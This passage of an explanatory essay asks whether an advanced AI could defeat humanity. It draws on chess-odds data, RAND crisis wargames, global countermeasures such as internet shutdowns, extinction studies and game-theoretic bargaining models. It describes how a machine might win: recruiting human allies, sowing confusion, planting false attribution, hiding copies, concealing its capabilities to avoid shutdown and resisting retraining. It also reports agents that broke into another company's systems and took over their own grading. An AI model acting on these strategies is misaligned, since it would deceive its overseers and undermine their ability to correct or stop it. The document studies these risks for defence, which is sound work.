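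In a 2026 challenge, the chess program Leela gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86 per cent in its first 300 games against strong players, including several international masters. After the organisers allowed slightly more time, Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a very high rating in fast chess, beat it 20–14. No other master or grandmaster reached an even score.

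More thinking time helps people a great deal. At a tournament in Jerusalem, players with an average rating of 2166 had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move. The program played without a rook and at its usual fast pace. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) records 18 wins for the program, 8 draws and 5 losses, a performance rating of about 2321. The same program had performed at about 2909 in games of a few minutes against some of the world's top fifty players. The gap of almost 600 points means the slower pace improved the humans' odds roughly thirtyfold. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a slow match with an extra knight, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, although the program was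 competitive in the games it played without the king's knight.

Even in slow games, using an advantage takes considerable skill. In Jerusalem, everyone who won with an extra rook had an accuracy of at least 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. But a large enough advantage makes up for a lack of skill. A commenter on *some data from leelapieceodds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had played about fifteen ordinary games of chess and reports beating the program after several attempts, when it had neither bishops nor knights. The post suggests that online results make the program look somewhat better than it is, but calls playing it a good corrective for people who expect structural advantages to beat intelligence every time.

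The chess results support titotal's claim that resources can beat intelligence, but the experiment with Stockfish makes the required advantage look smaller than it is. A program designed to play with fewer pieces can often beat masters despite starting without a rook. People do much better against it when they have time to think and can simplify the position. If this carries over to a real conflict, people would have a better chance if they could slow events down, while a machine would benefit from making them fast and confusing.

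Nobody knows what advantage over a superintelligence would be equivalent to an extra queen in chess. If people discovered the machine early, it might depend on them for electricity while facing every army in the world, which would probably give humans an advantage worth more than a queen. titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile flying at your server farm at 800 kilometres an hour, but accepts that the real world has secrets, new technologies and betrayals, all of which favour the cleverer side. Betrayals make the real world more like shogi, the Japanese form of chess, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. A machine that bribed an official or took over a fleet of drones would gain what its opponents lost. It might also have acted several times before anyone else knew there was a conflict.

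### Conquerors, chimpanzees and emus

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, but the city fell the next year. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, along with tens of thousands of local allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. Smallpox also killed a large part of the population. Writers on AI often cite the conquest as proof that a small force with better technology can topple an empire, but it is weak evidence about the effect of superior intelligence, because the Spaniards were not cleverer than the Aztecs.

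Cortés's allies are the part of the story most relevant to AI. He needed few soldiers of his own because he could exploit conflicts among the people already there, and Karnofsky expects machines to recruit human allies in much the same way. But one success is weak evidence of how often such ventures work. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and weapons comparable to Cortés's, and only a handful of the men survived.

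Chimpanzees are a better test of a gap in intelligence. AISafety.info argues that if all of them banded together against humanity, people would win easily, even if the two sides were equal in number. This is true of people today, with their rifles and radios, but an unarmed person alone in a forest would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee. Humans owe their advantage to knowledge built up over many generations, and for most of that time the advantage was much smaller. That slow start offers little reassurance about a machine, which could begin with most of what people have written down.

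Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, offers a counterexample in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus that were damaging crops, but the birds scattered and the army gave up. Cegłowski also asks how Stephen Hawking, who was paralysed, could have used his intelligence to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. He suggests that a machine on a server would also be unable to use force, and might understand people as poorly as people understand cats.

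The cat is the weaker example because, as MIRI points out, a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to catch it. People are also much easier than cats to influence with words. They respond to arguments, offers of money and threats, all of which a machine could make without a body.

MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. More recently, scientists have developed genetically modified mosquitoes that produce only sons, which inherit the trait, and such mosquitoes could wipe out a whole species. The Australians also lost very little when the emus won, and they could have tried much harder.

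This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence doesn't help, but it depends on the attacker being able to try again. The emus could not punish the army for its failure, whereas people who survived a machine's failed attack could cut its power, seize its servers and examine how it had worked. MIRI's reply applies best to a machine that can survive its early defeats, for example through hidden copies. Any other machine would have to win on its first attempt or wait until it was nearly certain of success.

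### What intelligence cannot remove

Faster thinking alone shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. Suppose the battery laboratory's six-month project consists of four months of thinking and two months of charging and discharging test cells. If the system did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take two months, so it could be at most three times as fast. A machine could also shorten the tests by running many at once, choosing them better or finding early signs of failure. But if a drug's side effects appear only after ten years, discovering them will take ten years unless the machine can predict them from existing evidence.

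Such evidence is often plentiful. Cegłowski objects that human children need many years in the world before they become intelligent. MIRI answers that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years carries out 100,000 consultations, about as many as Britain's health service provides in 3.6 hours. A machine trained on one year of the service's data would have the equivalent of about 50,000 years of medical experience. This depends on people having already recorded the consultations, so it would not work for a disease that nobody has seen or a weapon that nobody has tested.

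Other systems are hard to predict even with excellent data. Small errors in the initial measurements of the weather grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Measurements a million times more precise extend it by only about forty. Politics and war may well have similar limits. A machine might be no better than people at predicting an election two years ahead, and a plan that depended on fifty such predictions being right would fail.

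But a machine doesn't always need to predict events to control them, just as a sailor can cross an ocean without a perfect forecast by adjusting the sails as the wind changes. Unpredictability is more of an obstacle to long, rigid plans than to winning, and it would help the machine by making fast reactions more valuable. It also gives a cautious machine a reason not to start a fight whose outcome it cannot foresee.

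Some information cannot be worked out by reasoning alone. If someone chooses a 20-digit code at random and tells nobody, the machine would have to guess it, steal it or persuade the owner to give it away. MIRI acknowledges that all the computing power in the universe could not break a 2048-bit key of RSA, a widely used encryption method, by trying every possibility. But an intelligent attacker would look for another way in, such as a mathematical weakness in the encryption or an employee who keeps the key on a laptop.

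So these limits would slow a takeover and give people more chances to notice it. They count much more against a takeover within days than against one that takes years. They also matter more for new weapons, which require experiments, than for theft, persuasion or hacking, where most of the necessary knowledge already exists.

### Mathematics and computer security in 2026

By late 2026 AI had automated much of the work of mathematics. Nobody can list the steps of a proof before finding it, or Carlsen's moves before a chess game. AI's success in mathematics therefore supports the prediction that a clever machine will find winning moves nobody could specify in advance.

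The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant to Karnofsky's argument. None of the agents was a superintelligence, but together they broke into another company's systems. They numbered in the hundreds, though, far fewer than the 300 million workers in his calculation.

The agents also collected passwords, and a strong encryption key gives no protection against someone who already has the password. But defenders can use the same skills. MIRI noted in 2017 that people were already developing AI systems to find holes in programs so that the holes could be fixed.

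Mathematics and hacking suit machines unusually well. A computer can check a proof or test a break-in quickly, so an agent can make thousands of mistakes and learn from each. Neither required building a factory or waiting for a slow experiment, and a theorem does not get harder in response to attempts to prove it. Staff at Hugging Face and OpenAI could have intervened, but for most of the attack nobody was trying to stop the agents. None of these results shows how well machines would do against people who knew they were under attack and could still cut off the machines' electricity.

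## What people could do to stop such a machine

Before people can cut off a dangerous machine's electricity, they have to notice a problem, find its cause and agree on what to do. The engineer in the battery laboratory could do all of this in an evening, because the bill shows which system is spending the money and the fuse box is down the hall. A government would find it much harder if the machine had copied itself to computers in thirty countries.

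### Noticing

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 was discouraging because its security monitoring raised the alarm only after the agents had attacked Hugging Face and taken over a research cluster. A machine that saw people as obstacles would have more reason to hide than agents that wanted test scores. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that Christiano predicts such a machine would want people distracted or relying on things it had already hacked. He also expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). People would then have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

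Even a good alarm might not persuade anyone. Suppose a large company has 1,000 strange incidents a year, and one of them is the start of a takeover. Its monitoring catches a real attempt 99 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless incidents. That makes about 20 false alarms for every real one, so any given alarm has about a 1 in 20 chance of being real. A company that closed all its data centres at every alarm would soon go bankrupt. It would do better to pause one cluster for a few hours while somebody investigates, but this works only if the machine is still confined to that cluster.

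### Working out who did it

In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began running an exercise in responding to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". The runs had 50 participants in all, of whom 17 were current or former US government officials and staff and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour run, participants played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond.

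As the first turn begins, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have established that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

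Participants got stuck on who was responsible because the best responses to different culprits ruled each other out. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and thought the United States should respond by mobilising to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, it would need China's help quickly to lock down networks.

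A capable machine could plant evidence that pointed to Beijing, and the two countries best placed to stop it might then spend the crucial week preparing to fight each other. Even an honest investigation could give the machine time to spread. If it doubled the number of computers it controlled every day, it would have 128 times as many after a week.

Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and making plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These suggestions are probably the most useful result of the exercise, because a government could act on them without first settling an argument about evidence.

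### Deciding what to switch off

In every run, participants wanted to shut down the systems most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use or which were vulnerable. Private companies own many of these systems, and some manufacturers are abroad. Having nothing better, participants started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which names whole industries, such as energy and health care, rather than the specific pumps and substations that someone would have to shut down.

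Some participants proposed building physical off-switches into networked products, because a hacked system might ignore a command to shut down. Others worried about security and civil rights. The security worry is serious, since an attacker might also find a way to use a switch that officials can operate remotely.

Two groups also discussed the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that civilians might smash equipment needed to end the crisis. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government could not count on reaching its allies, the companies or the public.

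Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the situation in the second turn. The design of the exercise contributed a lot to this judgement, because Smith and colleagues had written the scenario in advance and nothing the players did in the first turn could stop the agents from spreading. The exercise shows what officials would want and do not have, including a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. It is much weaker evidence of who would win. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), is entirely about preparing for such emergencies.

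### Acting after the machine has spread

In the second turn, players' ideas for counterattacks ranged from isolating one data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulses. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the exercise, examines the extreme end of that range. He considers only measures the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes an opponent that has spread around the globe, or soon will, and can survive without human maintainers. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy. His findings therefore apply to a contest in which the easier options have already failed.

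The most violent measure is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, whose electric field induces a voltage in wires and other conductors. At the field's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, so the same conductor indoors would pick up about 50 volts. Large data centres, the most likely targets, may be especially well shielded.

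Strong pulses also cover little ground. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them receive more than three quarters of the peak strength. To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land, the United States would need about 150 explosions, spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover after each one. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. The pulses would also damage the power grids and communications that people need to fight the machine, while the machine might have backup copies and robots shielded from the pulses. Nobody can find out how well the plan works without trying it. Vermeer concludes that it may not be viable.

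Shutting down the internet would leave the machine running but make it harder for its copies to spread and work together. One method is for the largest network operators to all withdraw, at once, the announcements that show which addresses each network can reach. Nearly the whole internet would then become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and the US government would need to control almost all of them at the same moment.

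The domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers went down, most look-ups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of their data had expired. But the system exists mainly because people are bad at remembering long numbers, and a machine could keep its own list of addresses.

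A government could also cut the internet's physical connections. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, private cables and many connections within countries would keep working.

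A partial shutdown would be much better at stopping the machine from spreading than at stopping its copies from coordinating. A model with a trillion internal numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending a copy of it over a surviving link that carries one megabit per second would take about three months, but a 5,000-byte instruction to an existing copy would arrive in a fraction of a second.

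All these methods would hurt people too, since banks, traffic control, emergency services and armed forces depend on the internet. The methods would also only contain the machine, so people would still have to find and delete the remaining copies, and organise the search without the internet.

Vermeer thinks specialised defensive AI is more likely to work, although he calls it highly speculative. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the computers the machine was using and waste their capacity on useless calculations. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would find copies of the machine and delete them. Hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres, while the machine might have to find capacity on hacked devices.

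But a program that spreads on its own and breaks into computers is dangerous to release. If people kept the hunters under tight control, they might lose to a less constrained opponent. A kill switch in the digital vermin would let people remove them after the crisis, but the machine might find the switch and use it first. Vermeer suggests combining the measures, for example by sending in defensive AI and then shutting down the internet to limit the machine's spread. The hunters would have to go first because they need a network to reach their targets. He doubts that even a combination would be enough, and he puts more hope in prevention and in plans that governments agree on before a crisis.

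### Why "just shut it down" may fail

Christiano thinks people might fail to stop a machine long before anyone considered nuclear weapons. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said in his second Hinton Lecture that a machine working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government tried to reassert control, the machine could create confusion, so that ordinary people would not know whether AI had caused the problem or a government or technology company was abusing AI.

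An order to shut the machine down could collapse even if nobody sided with the machine, which, like Cortés, would mostly be using quarrels that existed before it arrived. Suppose a government orders every data centre in the country to close for a month because an uncontrolled machine is running in some of them. Hospitals lose their booking systems and shops can't take card payments. One company insists that its own models are safe. The opposition, three weeks before an election, suspects a power grab, and thousands of convincing videos seem to prove it right.

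Christiano expects a takeover to snowball. In El Diario de Sonora's account, a machine takes control of one company, spreads through the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, until it has displaced humanity entirely. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin introduces the lectures and says which advantages Christiano expects machines to have. They are largely those on Bostrom's list, plus drones and robots.

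Competition could also make people unwilling to stop. According to BetaKit, Christiano told the Toronto audience that not using powerful AI would also carry risks while other companies and countries were using it. He is particularly worried that the United States might conclude that further development is unsafe when an adversary already has the important technology. The United States would then have to either continue with something it considers dangerous or stop while the other country carries on. His proposed remedy, as Patel (2026) summarises it in *Paul Christiano*, is for laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a model had been stolen, a laboratory could not stop it by switching off its own copy.

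Some people doubt that an incident would escalate at all. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that this is where many of them disagree with Christiano. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that an incident would escalate, but he lists several milder outcomes. A machine that had taken over its own grading might collect its reward and lose interest in further control. It might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice while they could still undo the damage. The first outcome fits the agents at Hugging Face, but people could not rely on it with a machine that expected them to take the reward back.

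The RAND exercise suggests another weakness in the argument from confusion. Participants said they would favour more aggressive and disruptive measures if they were uncertain about further attacks. Confusion might therefore lead people to overreact instead of freezing, and if a machine staged mysterious attacks, they could cut the power to its data centres the same evening. Christiano's argument works better for a quiet takeover, in which nobody has died and every step looks like ordinary business, than for an attack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

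### What people have on their side

At first, people control nearly everything physical that a machine needs. The terabyte model would need about sixty times the memory of an ordinary laptop, so it could not hide on household computers as a virus does. Full copies would have to run mostly in data centres, which have owners, addresses and electricity bills. Governments could make them easier to find by monitoring shipments of advanced chips, keeping inventories and requiring chips that can report their location. The machine could make smaller versions of itself or rent servers under false names, but smaller versions would probably be less capable, and police could still go to the data centre where a rented server is kept.

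People also keep the machine's hardware working. Without staff and fuel deliveries, many power stations would stop within days or weeks. Chips would last longer: if 5 per cent of those still working failed each year and nobody made new ones, about 60 per cent would work after ten years and 8 per cent after fifty. To do without people altogether, a machine would need robots that could mine, refine, build, repair, and make more chips and robots. This would be an enormous project, because chip factories depend on specialised equipment and materials from many countries.

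This dependence limits how quickly a machine could act, and it gives people something to bargain with. But it would weaken if people built the robots and automated factories for ordinary commercial reasons, so a machine that didn't need to act quickly might only have to encourage the investment and wait.

A machine might also have trouble making itself more powerful. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a fictional model that escapes from its developers because it considers designing a successor too risky. To make a successor that shared its goals, it would have to secretly solve the problem that its developers had failed to solve. Until it did, people would face an opponent of roughly human ability. Several employees in the story also raise the alarm, and some real employees presumably would too.

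People could prepare by making infrastructure harder to attack. Participants in the RAND exercise wanted secure communications, manual controls and backup systems for finance, food and health care. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure even from a superintelligence. According to the post, such defences would also protect against criminals, hostile states and companies that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. They would work even if nobody could identify the attacker, which the players in the exercise struggled to do. One reason to doubt the paper's optimism is that new attacks still beat the Go program KataGo after its developer fixed a known weakness.

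Other AI systems could help to find such weaknesses first. In every run of the exercise, some participants argued that people would need AI to defend themselves against attacks by AI. Defenders would start with legal access to computers, electricity and the systems they had to protect, while an intruder would have to steal or buy all of these. But the defending AI systems would have to be reliable. If they had the same kind of training as the intruder, they might have the same unwanted goals, and people might find this out only in an emergency.

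### Killing everyone and defeating everyone

Before his paper on countermeasures, Vermeer co-wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, which RAND published in May 2025. He describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three started from the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked only whether a machine could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

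One study examined nuclear war, disease and climate change as ways a machine might cause human extinction, and found nuclear war the least likely to succeed. Even if a machine could launch every one of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive. The warheads could not hit everyone directly or irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

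Disease was a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a deliberate attack could probably kill a larger share, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To cause this, a machine would have to organise their production on a very large scale without international monitors stopping it.

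Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but cannot be ruled out, so the hypothesis did not fully hold. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarises the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to cause extinction alone. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That claim covers only the threats his team examined, not MIRI's scenario of extinction as a side effect.

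The team also identified four things a machine would need. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems behind the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. Finally, it would have to keep going without people, because some would survive the collapse of society and the machine would have to act again to kill them. If any one of these were missing, the attempt would fail.

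The last requirement means that killing people too early could also shut the machine down. If the bottle maximiser started a deadly pandemic while people still ran the power stations, it would soon lose its electricity and stop making bottles. A machine that planned well would wait until it could run without people, which would give them more time to discover what it was doing.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that a machine that had already taken control would have billions of years to kill everyone. It could force some people to kill others, as human regimes have done with simple technology. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle to a pandemic that has to work within months, but they would be a much smaller one to a machine that could search for them for centuries. This is a good answer to the claim that extinction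 would be too difficult, but it assumes the machine has already taken control, so it can't show that a machine would do so.

The RAND study was about extinction, so it does not show that people could avoid defeat. A pandemic that left 800,000 scattered survivors would not count as extinction, but those survivors could hardly take the world back from a machine that still had power stations and factories. A machine could also defeat people without having all four abilities. It would not need the wish to exterminate them. Nor would it need to be independent of them, because people might keep its power stations running under threat or for pay, as workers in occupied countries have often done. It would still need control of enough important systems, and enough human help or ignorance to keep that control. Christiano's account of allies and confusion describes how a machine might get these, and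 the machine could do so while it was still far too dependent on people to survive without them.

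## Whether opposed goals lead to war, trade or avoidance

A machine that wants what people have and would probably beat them in a fight might still prefer not to fight, because fighting destroys things both sides could use. If the bottle maximiser went to war over the world's sand and electricity, the fighting would wreck glassworks and power lines, and the machine would win less than it had fought for. People would lose even more, so both sides would have a reason to look for a deal first. Most human conflicts also end without a war.

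### Why a deal can beat fighting

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used a simple model to explain why rational opponents usually avoid war and why they sometimes fail to. Suppose people and a machine both want a prize worth 100, such as the output of all the world's power stations. If they fight, the winner takes everything. The machine has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and each side loses 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the machine and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to people. If they agree that the machine gets 65 and people keep 35, both do better than by fighting. The same is true of any split that gives the machine between 60 and 80. These splits form the bargaining range, the settlements that both sides prefer to war.

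The range is 20 wide because the two sides would together lose 20 in a war. It exists no matter how much their goals differ, even if the machine doesn't care about people at all.

A modest goal makes the range of acceptable deals much wider. Suppose the caretaker's factory needs only 1 of the 100. A war would give the machine a 70 per cent chance of keeping the factory, so it would prefer a reliable deal that gave it just 1. People would give up as much as 80 to avoid the war, so any deal that gave the machine between 1 and 80 would work.

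A deal inside the range can still be terrible for people. If the machine's chance of winning were 95 per cent, fighting would be worth 85 to the machine and −5 to people. People would then do better to accept nothing than to fight. A series of such deals could leave a machine deciding everything that happens on Earth, which would meet Christiano's definition of takeover even without any fighting.

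In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to machines of roughly human-level power. He concludes that there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally, because the usual reasons bargaining fails would be especially strong.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Suppose the machine still puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, but people put it at 40 per cent. People then expect fighting to be worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to them, and they won't accept less. The machine won't accept less than 60. The two demands add up to 110, so no split of 100 can satisfy both.

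A smaller disagreement would still allow a deal. If people put the machine's chance of winning at 55 per cent, they would demand only 35 per cent, and both sides would accept any split that gave the machine between 60 and 65 per cent. Given these losses from war, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120 per cent.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect people and machines to disagree widely about who would win a war between them. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely a machine is to win a war. Nobody has ever fought a war against machines, biological weapons might do nothing to a computer, and much of the fighting might take place on networks, faster than people can follow. Two equally ignorant sides could still agree that the odds were even and make a deal, but Goldstein expects people and machines to draw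 different conclusions from the same evidence. He also thinks many people would be overconfident because they can't imagine AI as anything but docile. Machines could be overconfident too, as KataGo was while it played into the trap that beat it.

Negotiations might fail, because either side could bluff to get a better deal. The machine could prove its strength by revealing the security holes it planned to exploit, but people would then close them.

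### When one side is getting stronger

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize of 100, and a war now would decide who gets both prizes. The machine has a 30 per cent chance of winning now but will have a 90 per cent chance in the second period. If people lose 10 by fighting, a war now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to them.

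If people keep the peace, they can get at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period, the machine could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it won't accept less, and people can keep at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to people, and they strike first.

Both sides could do better than war. If people took everything in the first period and the machine left them 40 in the second, people would end up with 140 and the machine with 60. The machine can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from a war now. It would promise this deal, but it would have no reason to keep its word once it had a 90 per cent chance of winning. This is a commitment problem, in which one side cannot make a promise that the other can trust it to keep later.

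In this example, people strike first only if they expect the machine's chance to rise above 80 per cent. According to Goldstein, Fearon found that rational opponents may be able to keep bargaining during a gradual shift in power. Goldstein worries that AI will gain power too fast for that. AI systems improve steadily with more computing power and data, some abilities appear quite suddenly, and AI systems could increasingly improve other AI systems. One of his historical parallels is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon.

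For people, striking first might just mean switching the machine off. But a machine that expected this would have reason to act before they did, or to hide how strong it was. Mohseni (2026) formally models the second possibility in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In this model, every highly capable machine hides its ability if people would halt any machine they knew to be highly capable, such machines are not too common, and hiding takes little effort and is hard enough to detect. Even a machine with good intentions hides if it wants to continue its work. People therefore can't tell when to strike, and catching a machine hiding its ability doesn't prove that it is misaligned.

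Some deals would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are granting the machine a right to improve itself, where each small improvement would make it a little stronger the next time the two sides negotiate, and granting people a right to an off-switch, which would make them stronger. He therefore recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. If people could keep the machine's chance of winning a war at 30 per cent, both sides would do better with any split that gave it between 25 and 35 per cent in each period than with war.

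### Keeping a war limited

Even after a war has started, both sides may want to limit it. Goldstein gives an example with made-up payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best by matching what the other does. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the other will too.

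Human enemies often reach that level of confidence without talking, by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These are limits so obvious that each side expects the other to notice them, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many work because both sides have something similar to lose, as when an army spares the enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

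A machine may have no cities, civilians or territory, so people might have nothing comparable to spare in a war. Its data centres may also stand inside human cities, which would make it hard to attack the machine without killing people. Goldstein suggests creating limits on such a war. Each human city could be paired with a computing cluster that people would destroy if the machine destroyed the city. People could also give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a conflict could be about its borders.

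The price list is sensible, since a machine would have chips and copies to lose even if it had no civilians. The territory is more doubtful, because it would give the machine the sort of safe headquarters that Karnofsky thinks it would need for a takeover, and so would shift power in the way Goldstein warns about elsewhere.

Some of the causes he lists don't involve rational bargaining. For example, as machines take over more jobs, a government might blame them for its economic problems and start a conflict to distract voters.

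Goldstein deliberately leaves out machines vastly stronger than people. Predicting the outcome of such a conflict takes no model of strategy, because the stronger side suffers less from a war as the gap in power grows. In Fearon's terms, if the machine had a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and a war would do it harm worth only 0.1, it would demand at least 99.8 of the 100. A bargaining range would still exist, since even a tiny harm is worth avoiding, but people could keep at most 0.2. Goldstein's conclusions therefore apply to a period in which machines are strong enough to fight but could still lose.

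### Trust or strike first

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes a related game in which people must decide whether to leave a machine running. They can trust the machine or try to shut it down first, and the machine can cooperate or seize control. Both sides do well if people trust a machine that cooperates. If people trust a machine that seizes control, they lose nearly everything, and if they shut down one that would have cooperated, they lose the benefits of having it.

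Whether the machine would gain by seizing control depends on how much it values later rewards, the risk of shutdown and its losses from a takeover. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 at every step and values a reward one step later at 99 per cent of the same reward now. If people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperating is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. A takeover removes the risk of shutdown and is worth 99 minus the losses. The machine therefore gains by taking over if it loses less than about 49 steps' worth of reward in doing so. A machine that values the next step's reward at only 50 per cent wouldn't take over even if it would lose nothing in the takeover and the risk of shutdown were 50 per cent per step.

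Saklakov argues that no stable peace is possible if the machine would lose nothing by taking over. People who understood its incentives would try to shut it down, and the machine, expecting this, would have no reason to cooperate. If the machine would lose by taking over, peace is possible but not certain. People who wrongly feared an attack would still strike first, so the machine would have to be trustworthy and people would have to be able to tell that it was.

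The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant being switched off for good, the patient machine would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success (50.25 ÷ 99), even if trying had no other downside. The model also leaves out deals. If people could convince the machine that the risk of shutdown was only 0.1 per cent per step, cooperating would be worth about 91, and the machine would try to take over only if its chance of success was above 92 per cent. So a promise of safety could do a lot to keep the peace if the machine believed it, but it would be difficult to make the promise believable.

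### Contracts and property for machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and his co-author Goldstein argue that a simple promise not to switch machines off would fail. They start from present law, under which AI companies own their systems. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the company will want to retrain the system or switch it off. The system then has reason to resist, which gives people even more reason to shut it down.

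They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose each side gets 50 if neither attacks and 20 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 70 and its victim gets nothing. An attacker gets 70 instead of 50 against a peaceful opponent, and 20 instead of nothing against a hostile one. So both sides attack and get 20 each, although each could have had 50.

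Threatening to punish the machine wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to shut it down. As machines became more capable, people couldn't credibly promise to respect a machine's legal right not to be switched off, and any benefit the right gave one side would come at the other's expense.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. Courts could not enforce a promise between people and machines not to destroy each other, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue, but they could enforce billions of small contracts. For example, a machine might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Each deal leaves both parties slightly better off, and an attack would end all future deals.

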